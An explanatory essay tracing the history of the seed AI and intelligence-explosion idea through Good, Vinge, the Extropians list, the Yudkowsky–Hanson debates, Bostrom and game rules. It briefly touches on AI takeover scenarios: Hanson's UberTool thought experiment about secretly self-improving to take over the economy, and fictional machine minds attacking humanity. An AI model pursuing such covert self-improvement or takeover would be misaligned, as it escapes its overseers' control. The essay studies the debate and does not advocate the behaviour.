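# Seed AI and Posthuman Machine Minds in Science Fiction and Transhumanist Thought

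## What seed AI and posthuman AI mean, and where the ideas came from

A seed AI is a hypothetical computer program that can improve its own design, use the better design to find further improvements, and repeat this until it is far more intelligent than any human. A posthuman AI is any machine mind beyond the human level. In some stories programmers write one from scratch, and in others a person becomes one. Both ideas have older roots, but they took their familiar form in the 1990s, when science fiction writers and transhumanists (people who think humans should use technology to exceed their present limits) were reading and responding to each other's work.

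Much of that exchange happened on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for transhumanists. On 7 September 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught teenage writer on AI, announced on the list *Coding A Transhuman AI*, a design document for a self-improving machine. The document was about half finished and already 210 kilobytes long. Its four alternative titles included "The Art of Seed AIs" and "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps".

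The term "Power", with a capital letter, comes from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). The outermost region of the novel's galaxy is the Transcend, and the reviewer for Kirkus Reviews described its inhabitants as "godlike Powers", a state that many lesser races hope to reach. Readers of the list would have recognized the reference, since they had been arguing about the book for years. In November 1996 Crosby, in *Zones of Thought*, was already defending Vinge's galaxy against a list member who thought it a gimmick for letting ordinary humans see the Powers. Two days later, in *Re: Zones of Thought*, Yudkowsky complained that Vinge had got the Powers wrong. He wrote that a genuine Power would not have let the book's villain surprise it, and could have rewritten the physics of the galaxy whenever it liked. His complaint makes sense only if "Power" had become the name of something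 he expected to exist, which a novelist could therefore be mistaken about.

Yudkowsky borrowed more from Vinge than a joke in a title. In a second post on the same evening, *Human AI to superhuman*, he used "Transcend Point" for the stage at which self-improvement begins to sustain itself, and supposed that a full-fledged Power might be able to start a singularity from a Mac Plus, a small home computer of the 1980s. But he took mostly vocabulary from Vinge. The design document's table of contents consists of programming topics such as memory, causality, goals, and compilers that compile themselves.

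### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Game writers often shorten "artificial superintelligence" to ASI. Both terms describe a mind's level of ability, however it was reached.

Yudkowsky defined "seed AI" most plainly in *Re: AI*, a mailing-list post of November 1999, as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It uses each gain in intelligence to redesign itself to a still higher level, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to create nanotechnology, machinery that builds things at the scale of molecules. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. If it speeds up until the AI leaves human intelligence far behind, the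 result is an intelligence explosion.

The definition doesn't require the seed to be clever at the start, but later usage blurred this. The community site LessWrong describes a seed AI as an AGI that rewrites its own code without human help, but one that would probably begin with "minimal intelligence". Strictly speaking, these descriptions conflict, because an AGI has human-level abilities by definition. It makes more sense to treat the seed as any program that can start the loop of self-improvement, and AGI as a level it may reach later.

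The singularity, in Vinge's sense, is the point after which greater-than-human minds drive events and human forecasts fail. People already knew in 1998 that the word was slippery. When the economist Robin Hanson organised an online discussion that summer, he asked specifically about Vinge's version to avoid, he said, an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky answered in *Re: Singularity* that Vinge had noticed the singularity, not invented it. Vinge was more modest in *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998). He claimed only that superhuman intelligence looks like a plausible result of some more years of technical progress, and that progress after that would be harder for us to understand than any past advance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a comment that Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, separated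 three claims: that progress becomes almost vertical, that superintelligence arrives, and that nobody can predict what follows. He doubted the third even if the first two held.

A transhuman is a person extensively changed by technology but still recognisably human. A posthuman is a being, either modified or built, that is too far beyond humans to count as one. An upload is a person's mind copied from the brain and run as software. In an answer he drafted for the list in August 1998, Bostrom described uploading as scanning the brain's synaptic structure and carrying out the same computations on a computer. He added that you might expect to survive this if you think of yourself as information (memories, values, attitudes) rather than as the grey matter that holds it.

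### Good's argument

The core idea comes from a few sentences by the British statistician I. J. Good, in a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

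Good's definition does imply that the machine could design a better one, but not that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. An explosion also requires that the next improvement not be so much harder to find that the search uses up the extra intelligence. Good did not argue for this. Nearly fifty years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky still agreed with an earlier complaint that there had been very little attempt to deal with Good's thesis formally, and considered the returns on reinvested thinking the key issue.

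Good also traced the idea to science fiction. He found it curious that people so seldom made the point elsewhere, remarked that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously, and then described a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one. The exchange of ideas between fiction and the theory of machine intelligence was therefore already present in the founding text, before the Extropians.

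### Vinge's four routes and his dates

Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote novels. In March 1993 he gave a paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which opens with the forecast that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He named four ways it might happen:

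- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
- The link between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge thought that amplifying human minds was very likely easier than building pure AI, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans. He guessed that a person with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Readers tend to remember only the first route on his list, but the list includes both senses of "posthuman AI", the machine that outgrows us and the human who becomes part of a machine.

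Vinge recalled a jibe by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, and he committed himself to a range: he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The first date has long passed, and the second is still a few years away. He based the range mostly on a trend in hardware, on which the first three routes depend, but in 1993 estimates of how much hardware a mind needs varied enormously. Vinge reported on a workshop held the year before at the computer maker Thinking Machines. Most participants thought machines as powerful as a human brain were ten to forty years away. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people usually assume, which might put the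 machines short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if this last group was right, hardware might become very powerful without ever waking up, and there might never be a singularity.

Vinge took the idea of runaway machine intelligence from Good, whom he quoted at length, but he did not share Good's reassuring view of it. He thought people would have no more chance of using such a machine as a tool than a rabbit or a robin has of using a person. His quotation from Good stops just before the sentences in which Good recommends taking science fiction seriously. Vinge traced the word "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Stanislaw Ulam remembered a conversation about technology speeding up towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman minds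 as the essence of the singularity.

### Why novelists and AI designers shared a conversation

The Extropians, whose institute the philosopher Max More co-founded, took their name from "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy. They leaned libertarian and were optimistic about life extension, space, uploading and AI. They were part of a wider movement, transhumanism. In the formal definition that Bostrom (2014) reproduced in *Introduction—The transhumanist FAQ*, transhumanism affirms that it is possible and desirable to improve the human condition fundamentally through applied reason, chiefly by eliminating ageing and greatly enhancing human abilities. The less often quoted second half of the definition adds that transhumanism is also the study of the promises and dangers of such technologies. Anthropologists have been more critical. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes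 the movement as a mainly American, secular project whose picture of life after humanity is narrow and tied to particular civilisational and racialised ideas of intelligence.

People with these interests mixed with novelists partly because Vinge was both. His own explanation was that writers of "hard" science fiction ran into the problem first, because their work is to tell specific stories about what technology may do. They had once been able to set their wilder ideas millions of years ahead. Now, he wrote, they felt an opaque wall across the future, and it was close. Careful extrapolation ended in the unknowable, and even an interplanetary civilisation looked posthuman.

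Discussions of superintelligence also drew on novels because nobody had observed a superhuman mind, so fiction supplied the worked examples. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* (1998) lists reasons why superintelligences might leave humans alone, and most of the entries refer to a book. He gave a moderate probability to such minds departing from our universe, as in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, and a low probability to their setting aside a sliver of their computing capacity for the race that made them, as in Greg Egan's *Permutation City*. He marked the zones of *A Fire Upon the Deep* "not plausible". Sorting fictional scenarios by likelihood is reasonable, as long as one remembers that they were on the list because they made good books.

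*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people Hanson invited to comment, who came from a mix of fields. They included novelists such as Gregory Benford and David Brin, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the economist Hal Varian, and Good himself. Thirteen sent comments (Good was not one of them), and Vinge replied. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list.

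Yudkowsky's announcement came on the second day and was in effect an answer to More. In the debate over the novelist's essay, More had no doubt that human-level AI would come at some point, but he saw no reason why drastic superintelligence should follow at once. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. He tried to write down which properties of a seed AI would settle it, and the notes grew into a separate page, the first public design for a seed AI. He concluded that progress would stall for a while and then jump past the human level.

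### Who had the idea first

Karl Schroeder's novel *Ventus* contains something very like a seed AI. People build a machine that knows how to build a machine smarter than itself, which builds another, until the machines are so far beyond their makers that humans call them gods. Researchers also send "seeds" to a distant planet, where these grow into the Winds, the machine intelligences that run its weather and wildlife. Some readers have asked whether Yudkowsky deserves the credit he usually gets.

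Yudkowsky was using "seed AI" in public by 7 September 1998 and probably a few weeks earlier. Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, told the list on 17 August that the thirteen comments were already online. Yudkowsky's comment contains the phrase "seed" AI, but he revised the text at least once and may have added the word later. In November 1999 he said that he had invented the term. His correspondent replied that people on a philosophy list had been discussing "Seed AI" about eight months before, apparently as a fancy name for artificial life. In *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky answered that he had used the term even earlier, and allowed that the artificial-life people might have come up with the same words for something else. He announced a rewritten version of the design in May 2000, in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, and used "seed" again in the description. *Ventus* came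 out on 1 December 2000, according to Kirkus Reviews.

The idea is harder to attribute. Schroeder has said that the book took seven years, off and on, so he may well have begun it before Yudkowsky posted anything. Nothing in the record suggests that either borrowed from the other. Who came first matters little, because the step they share, in which a machine designs a better machine, which then designs a better one, is Good's, and Good had seen it in science fiction. Yudkowsky added the name and tried to explain how such a machine would work inside.

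### Two senses of "posthuman AI"

Little more than a decade after the 1998 debate, games were using its vocabulary. *Eclipse Phase*, a role-playing game first published in 2009, is set after a war between humanity and its machines, and the Extropians have become one of its political factions. The game's glossary is useful because it lists all the categories in one place.

| Term | Meaning in the game | Starts as |
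|---|---|---|
| ALI (artificial limited intelligence) | Lacks the full human range and cannot learn outside its speciality | Software |
| AGI | Thinks and learns at a level equivalent to a human | Software |
| Seed AI | Can improve itself recursively and so rise rapidly to "god-like" intelligence | Software |
| ASI | Has no entry of its own; the label covers the TITANs, which attacked humanity, and the friendly Prometheans | Software |
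| Infomorph | A digitised mind running without a body | A person or software |
| Transhuman | An extensively modified human | A person |
| Posthuman | Someone modified so extensively as to be no longer recognisably human | A person |

The list of software terms is a little misleading as a ranking, because AGI and ASI are levels of intelligence, while a seed AI could in principle be at any level. The game also defines a seed AI as one that quickly reaches god-like intelligence, which makes the most disputed claim about such machines part of the term's meaning. By contrast, Yudkowsky's 1999 definition allowed for the self-improvement loop to stop at the limits of the hardware.

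Some transhumanist definitions of "posthuman" are broader than the one in the game's glossary, which applies the word to someone who used to be human. Early transhumanist usage was close to this. *FAQ: General questions*, a draft that circulated on the Extropians list in July 1998, defines a posthuman as "a human successor" that has undergone a transformation. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* uses the word in the same sense, for people who have shed disease and ageing and gained sharper minds and more refined emotions. But in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) also includes completely synthetic artificial intelligences that were never people, alongside enhanced uploads and biological humans who have undergone many small but cumulatively profound changes. Bostrom's version was the movement's official one, published by the World Transhumanist Association, and the Lifeboat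 Foundation's copy lists Yudkowsky among the many contributors.

"Posthuman AI" is therefore a loose label. It can mean a machine that has surpassed humans or a person who has become such a machine, and writers often switch between the two meanings without saying so. The difference matters most for what the mind will want, because an upload starts with a person's memories and attachments, while a program starts with whatever its designers managed to put in. Yudkowsky used the word "Power" for both. In 1996 he described the Powers as "our future selves", and by 1998 he was describing a Power as something to build in 38 steps.

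## How a seed AI is supposed to improve itself

Yudkowsky's 1998 account of how a seed AI would work uses three quantities. Power is the computing power of the hardware that the program runs on (not a "Power" in Vinge's sense of a godlike mind). Intelligence is what the program can do, such as writing better code or inventing new technology. Efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of a given amount of power, so a well-written program on a slow computer may be at least as intelligent as a clumsy one on a fast computer.

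In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky connected the three in a loop:

1. Power and efficiency together determine how intelligent the AI is.
2. A more intelligent AI is a better programmer, so it can make its own code more efficient.
3. The more efficient code makes it more intelligent on the same hardware.
4. The AI goes over its code again, and may now find improvements it missed the first time.

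Computing power is not part of the self-improvement loop at first. Yudkowsky assumed that it would be constant in the short term, or would at least have a fixed maximum, even if that maximum was the whole internet. Ordinary progress in computer chips would increase it only over months. It would rise sharply only when the AI became clever enough to improve the hardware, for example by designing better circuits.

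Whether the AI keeps improving depends on how much each gain in intelligence helps it make the next one. Suppose the AI becomes 10% more intelligent, which lets it find changes worth another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains shrink toward zero and add up to about 20%. Yudkowsky called this a bottleneck. But if each 10% gain leads to another gain of 10% or more, the AI keeps improving. He thought an AI might get through some bottlenecks by searching ten times as widely, even if that meant running ten times as slowly, but this wouldn't help if the basic design was the obstacle.

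### The Transcend Point

The Transcend Point is the point at which the loop of self-improvement begins to sustain itself. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI would reach it when it understood its own architecture (the overall design of its program), writing that architecture was "probably the Transcend Point". He also claimed, though not strongly, that architecture would be the last bottleneck.

He based the guess partly on the reasoning that a program that doesn't understand its own architecture can only speed up what it already does, while one that does can write new abilities or design a better AI. He also had a precedent in EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb. Its acknowledged weakness was that it could not program new subject areas for itself.

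In his post of 7 September, Yudkowsky expected the AI to stall somewhere short of human intelligence, then improve sharply, stopping only once it was clever enough to build new infrastructure rapidly. He placed the Transcend Point before a "Singularity Point", at which the AI begins to increase its power as well as its efficiency.

Yudkowsky expected the snap to carry the AI past the human level because he thought a program with all the human abilities would already be well beyond human. He imagined combining the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten him. The combined player could wonder where to put a queen and, a fraction of a second later, have checked a million moves in the background. Yudkowsky also suggested giving an AI a "codic cortex", a sense for computer code like the sense for shapes that our visual cortex gives us. In his view, human programmers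 write code the way someone without a visual cortex would do geometry. An AI that merely equalled us overall would therefore be far better than us at programming, the skill on which the self-improvement loop depends.

The size of the jump would depend on how inefficient the first version was. If it needed a hundred times the computing power of a brain, then by the time its code was as efficient as the brain's, the original mind would take up only 1% of the hardware, leaving the rest free for further growth. If good programming let the AI run on a tenth of a brain's computing power, it would have no such reserve and might stay at the human level for years, while hardware power doubled two or three times. Yudkowsky thought this could delay the jump by ten years at most.

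### A toy version of the loop

The following equation is a toy, meant only to show what people were disagreeing about:

dI/dt = k × I^p

Here I is intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall speed. The exponent p sets how much being more intelligent helps in finding the next improvement. A mind four times as intelligent as before improves twice as fast if p is 0.5, four times as fast if p is 1, and eight times as fast if p is 1.5. If I starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, intelligence starts out growing at 10% a year whatever the value of p.

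| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

When p is 1, the solution is ordinary exponential growth. For any other p, the solution is I^(1−p) = 1 + (1−p)kt, where t is the time in years. With p at 1.5, this becomes 1/√I = 1 − 0.05t. The right-hand side reaches zero at year 20, so I becomes infinite then. The first quadrupling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into twenty years.

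The three cases are hard to tell apart after one year, so a short record of early progress is little help in working out which one you are in. A value of p above 1 doesn't guarantee fast growth. If p is 1.1, intelligence reaches only about 9.3 by year 20 and becomes infinite at year 100.

It also matters whether p stays constant. Suppose p is 1.5 until intelligence reaches 4 at year 10, then drops to 0.5 because the remaining improvements are harder to find (with k adjusted so that the speed doesn't jump at the changeover). Intelligence at year 20 is then 16, even though growth over the first ten years looked exactly like an explosion.

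*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the same equation, with r for p, to study AI systems that help build their successors. Its author doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity; people who use these models expect them to stop fitting before that point. The paper also considers how long one trip round the loop takes. If each AI needs, say, a month to produce the next, growth can be extremely fast but never vertical, however large each improvement is. In the toy example, the last few quadruplings before year 20 would have to take minutes, then microseconds.

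Yudkowsky would not have liked this toy model much. Later in September 1998 he told Hanson that no simple equation for growth rates was of real value, because it left out the detail needed for a realistic discussion of AI. He was right that a single number for intelligence leaves out a lot. But his forecast of a stall followed by a sudden jump is a claim about the shape of a curve, and in the model that shape depends on p.

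### Does the human level mark a ceiling?

More, whose doubts had prompted the model, accepted that a human-level AI could easily become faster, but not that it would soon become much smarter. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet human cognitive scientists have not managed to raise anyone to a higher level. A single AI might think much faster than a single scientist, but a community of scientists can also do a lot of thinking by dividing the work. More didn't think the extra speed would make a major difference unless someone had fundamentally better ideas about intelligence. He allowed that enormous improvements might come within years, decades or centuries.

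Before answering this objection, Yudkowsky strengthened it by pointing out that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence. That might be a coincidence, or it might reflect a universal bottleneck, in which case it is a reasonable guess that AIs will get stuck at the human level too.

Yudkowsky answered that human intelligence doesn't wire human brains. Genes lay down an architecture, and a much simpler process connects the neurons. Any bottleneck would be in that process, so we can't infer from it where a mind that rewrites itself would stall. This is a good answer to the worry about a universal ceiling, but it gives no positive reason to think that self-improvement would continue past the human level. Yudkowsky himself wrote that if he suddenly gained the ability to reprogram his own neurons, he would probably cripple himself by accident before his intelligence took off.

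### Hanson's three points

Hanson replied the next day. He asked where Yudkowsky's conclusions came from, if not from comparison with other cases in which intelligence has grown. Humans have been making themselves more capable for a very long time, and Hanson drew three lessons from the record:

- **Easy gains come first.** Smarter creatures can carry out any given improvement more easily, but they have already used up the easiest ones.
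- **Growth is social.** The whole world economy improves together, and no single creature improves itself alone.
- **Big wins are rare.** Growth comes mainly from the accumulation of many small improvements.

In the toy equation, using up the easy gains lowers p. If growth is social, a lone AI starts with a very small k, because it has to do by itself what a whole economy normally does. If big wins are rare, there is no reason to expect a sudden jump in p or k.

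Yudkowsky answered that a seed AI differs in kind from all these cases, because evolution optimising humans is "A" being optimised by "B", while a seed AI is "C" being optimised by "C". He thought that even people controlling their own genetics would be a more roundabout process than a program rewriting itself. Each gain either sustains the next or doesn't, so he expected sharp jumps and long bottlenecks, with little in between. He explained his conclusions by saying, in effect, that he had designed the system and this was how he thought it would work.

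Two days later Hanson pointed out that cultures also optimise themselves, since they can choose what adults teach the young. He was unconvinced by Yudkowsky's view that the history of AI was a few big wins among many failures. He argued that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He added that Lenat himself had drawn the opposite lesson from EURISKO, that progress now depended on collecting many small chunks of knowledge. Hanson accepted that there had been sudden breakthroughs in human history, but he said they had changed how fast people progressed without producing an instant leap in what they had. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years.

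A system that improves itself differs from one improved by something else, but that difference doesn't settle the argument. All three columns of the table describe a system that improves itself, so knowing that a system does this shows that p matters, but not what p is.

### Ideas on a list, rungs on a ladder

Hanson kept asking for the missing step, and later that month he translated Yudkowsky's description into equations in which the AI's rate of success at improving its power, code or intelligence depends on its present level of all three. In *Fwd: AI big wins*, Yudkowsky (1998) accepted the translation with one minor quibble, then argued that the resulting curve would be "either flat or sharp" for any reasonable function.

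This is mathematically wrong. Hanson had given the general rule that growth is slower than exponential if each extra unit of intelligence adds less to the speed of improvement than the one before, and faster if it adds more. The column for p = 0.5 keeps rising, but not sharply.

Yudkowsky had better arguments than that one. He wrote that an AI can't use the same trick over and over, so after a small gain the next gain is likely to be zero. But a big gain frees enough computing power for a major redesign, which is likely to bring another big gain. He also thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if a machine that thinks at such different speeds from ours improved at just the rate that looks slow and steady to humans. This has some force for an AI working alone, but much less while people are doing a large part of the work, because their pace then limits the pace of the whole project.

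Hanson made his case most clearly in his reply. He imagined an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which would either fail or make it 10% better. As the AI improves, it can test and carry out each idea more quickly. But it tries the most promising ideas first, so it has to go through more and more of them to find one that works, and those that work take more effort. He asked why the AI's abilities should "get better faster than the problems get harder".

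Yudkowsky thanked Hanson for the argument, which was the kind he had wanted to hear, and agreed that at any one level of intelligence the ideas would run out like this. But he cared more about whether the AI could reach a new level, where it would think of things that were not on the old list. He compared this to climbing a ladder on which each rung lengthens the climber's arms. The climber either reaches the next rung and goes on to the top, or hangs there until a human helps. He suggested that human science looks steady only because it mixes many levels of talent, and that if every physicist had the same mind, physics would not move past Newton until they all became Einsteins.

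Hanson granted that the AI could add to its list, but he said that people can do the same in most other kinds of growth, and that this has rarely made growth faster than exponential.

Economists have a formula for Hanson's question, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it to AI. Let λ be how far extra research effort turns into extra progress (it is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way), and β the rate at which ideas become harder to find. If AIs do the research on a fixed stock of computers, p equals 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 only if λ is larger than β. This version measures the efficiency of the AI's code, not its intelligence, so strictly speaking it describes an explosion of cheap labour. It is still close to what Yudkowsky had in mind in 1998, when he too held computing power constant and asked how far better code could take the AI.

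### What makes a program a seed

A very capable AI is not necessarily a seed AI. A program might do the work of a lawyer or a chemist brilliantly but have no means of changing its own design. A program can also change itself without being a seed AI in any useful sense. An optimising compiler, which rewrites programs so that they run faster, can also rewrite its own code. The result is a faster compiler with the same optimisation methods, so running it on its own code again achieves almost nothing.

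In a series of papers between 2001 and 2007, Yudkowsky tried to say what was missing. In *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), he warned that building a seed does not avoid the hard problem of building intelligence, because a program gains little from self-improvement until it has some intelligence to apply.

Yudkowsky (2002) compared this with human evolution in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which came out in print in 2007. Evolution can't plan ahead, so it built very complicated brains before it stumbled on general intelligence. Programmers can plan, so they could start with crude parts that already work together as a complete, if "imbecilic", mind. Whatever intelligence this mind has can then help build the rest. A seed can therefore be much less capable than a specialised program and still be more worrying. Yudkowsky nevertheless thought that even a primitive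 mind would take a tremendous amount of engineering, and he blamed AI's past failures on the search for a single key to intelligence.

### The argument resumes in 2008

Ten years after their first exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky had the argument again at much greater length on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI suddenly becoming far more capable.

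Yudkowsky argued that past growth might be a poor guide to future growth because the process making the improvements had stayed almost unchanged. Cats evolved without changing how natural selection works, and scientists build on earlier science with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. Occasionally a development does improve the process itself, as sex did for evolution and writing did for human thought, and progress then speeds up. An AI that could rewrite all of its own code could change every part of itself, including the part that makes the improvements.

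Yudkowsky compared this to folding a graph in on itself. If a labourer pushes a wheelbarrow at a constant speed, the graph of its position is a straight line. If its speed is proportional to the distance it has already travelled, the graph is an exponential. In the toy equation this moves p from 0 to 1, which isn't enough for an explosion. But Yudkowsky thought that the products of evolution and science were already accelerating, and folding a curve that already bends upwards makes it steeper.

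He also responded to the worry that each step might need exponentially more work. Selection pressure on our ancestors was roughly constant, yet each step towards human intelligence does not seem to have taken exponentially longer. This is the best evidence he offered that the problems don't get harder too quickly, though it covers only progress up to the human level. He admitted that such analogies were good for qualitative predictions at best.

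As a test case, Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to secretly improve a set of tools by using those same tools, until it can burst out and take over the world economy. He asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance. He then pointed to the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who had come close to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. The tools were as good an idea as he had thought, but they had not made his team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson argued that this was because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

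Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure to a difference in how quickly and directly a system's output feeds back into the system. Engelbart's mouse did not give him a better brain. This distinction seems fair, and it makes the case less damaging to seed AI than it first looks. But Hanson also objected that the whole story depended on which innovations counted as improving the improver. Economists had studied for decades which changes raise growth rates, whereas Yudkowsky was relying on a new, untested theory.

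Neither of them changed position much. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post published on 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky concluded, according to LessWrong's summary, that a process applied to itself should either "flatline, or FOOM", and that progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely. He had said much the same in 1998. By 2013 he was more interested in how to find out which view was right. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he proposed that each side write down its curves for the return on reinvested intelligence and state which ones it thought history had already ruled out.

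### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought these arguments to a wide audience, Bostrom restated the loop as an equation in which the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design work going into the AI, whether from the AI itself, its makers or the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve.

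Bostrom called the point after which the AI's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's does "crossover". *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* credits both him and Yudkowsky with the idea of a threshold for self-improvement, but crossover differs from the Transcend Point, which depends on whether the gains keep coming. An AI past crossover could do all of its own research and still hit a bottleneck if recalcitrance rose fast enough.

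The fraction converts easily into the toy equation if we assume that optimisation power is proportional to intelligence after crossover. Then p is 1 if recalcitrance stays constant, 0.5 if it rises with the square root of intelligence, and 1.5 if it falls in inverse proportion to that square root. More's and Hanson's doubts were mostly about recalcitrance, while Yudkowsky's talk of "C" optimising "C" was about where the optimisation power comes from, which is one reason they so often failed to address each other's arguments.

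Bostrom argued that recalcitrance might be low around the human level. An AI that had just learned to read well could work through a whole library, and its makers could buy it more computers. Most dramatically, programmers might have everything in place except a single insight. When they found it, the AI could go from below the human level to far above it without stopping in between. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's snap of 1998, and Hanson's old objection that big wins are rare applies to it too, because nearly all the other ideas would have to depend on the one that was missing.

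## Where self-improvement could fail or slow down

A self-improving AI might cripple itself by accident, as Yudkowsky expected he would if he could rewrite his own neurons. *Godhood by the numbers*, a post on the forum for the game *Eclipse Phase*, illustrates how the risk adds up, using home-made rules for a player's AGI that tries to become a god. Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist and risk researcher, posted it as Arenamontanus.

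### Rolling dice to become a god

A player of *Eclipse Phase* tests a skill by rolling two ten-sided dice and reading them as a number from 00 to 99. The attempt succeeds if the number is equal to or below the skill. A double above the skill, such as 88 against a skill of 80, is a critical failure, and a roll of 99 is always a critical failure.

Sandberg gives the AGI a data centre as its body and lets it make about one attempt a day to improve itself. It can improve five things: its basic mental abilities, the upper limit on them, the bonus its hardware adds to them, its skill at programming AI and its skill at designing hardware. Each success raises one of the five by a level. After an ordinary failure, the AGI can try again at a higher difficulty or work on something else. Its abilities eventually grow faster and faster unless it is very unlucky and gets stuck, in which case it needs outside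 help or has to sacrifice about a quarter of its progress.

A critical failure is a serious design mistake that the AGI notices only after building too much on top of it. A programming mistake might leave it with new motives or a mental disorder. Sandberg finds megalomania boring and suggests hypochondria instead. A hardware mistake might open a security hole, split off part of the mind as a separate AGI that refuses to rejoin, or let in an alien virus designed to infect seed AIs.

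Sandberg worked out the odds for a programming skill that starts at 80 with no penalties. At first, both 88 and 99 are critical failures, so each roll carries a 2% risk. Once the skill reaches 88, only 99 is a critical failure, and the risk falls to 1%.

| Levels | Rolls | Risk per roll | Chance of at least one critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 88 | 10 | 2% | 18% (Sandberg rounds it to 20%) |
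| 88 to 99 | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 1% | 63% |
| The whole climb | 120 | 2%, then 1% | 73% |

The last figure is 1 − (0.98^10 × 0.99^110). If all five tracks carried the same risk and flaws in them were independent, only about 1 run in 700 would finish without a flaw in any track.

These odds assume that the risk never falls below 1% and that the AGI never catches a flaw in time. If it caught half of its critical failures, 1 run in 26 would complete all five tracks without an uncaught failure, and if it caught nine in ten, about half would. But Sandberg's example is a best case, because his full rules subtract half the skill's current level from each programming roll. With that penalty, the AGI would average about six critical failures in programming alone on the way to 200.

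Sandberg chose the numbers to make a good game, so they aren't evidence about real software. But the arithmetic applies to any long series of changes in which some mistakes are permanent, so an AI that was brilliant at thinking of changes to itself but mediocre at checking them would probably ruin itself.

He called this kind of fast takeoff "rather fictional" because it assumes that only intelligence matters and that practical experience adds little, a view the writer Kevin Kelly calls "thinkism". He thought a real seed AI would learn by doing, while other AIs developing alongside it gave it feedback and helped it avoid pitfalls. These other AIs would improve its odds of developing without a deep flaw and make it less likely that one AI would pull far ahead of the rest.

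### Proofs that it can't be done

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, collected the arguments that self-improvement must stall. One argument, close to Sandberg's dice, is that bugs that don't harm performance are hard to find, so they can build up over generations as mutations do. Eventually they may impair the AI's ability to judge whether its next version is better.

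Even without bugs, it is hard to say what counts as an improvement. A change may make a program better at chess and worse at poker. To raise its general intelligence, an AI has to test for intelligence above its own level, and Yampolskiy noted that nobody knew how to do this. The problem is less serious where results are easy to check. For example, a programmer can time a program to see whether it is faster, even if they couldn't have written it.

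He also described the "Munchausen obstacle": perhaps no mind can fully understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand how its own brain works. The problem could get worse as a mind improves, if a more complex mind needs disproportionately more intelligence to understand itself. This would stop a designer who has to understand everything before changing anything. But engineers don't work that way, and AI companies have improved their models for years while understanding little of what goes on inside them.

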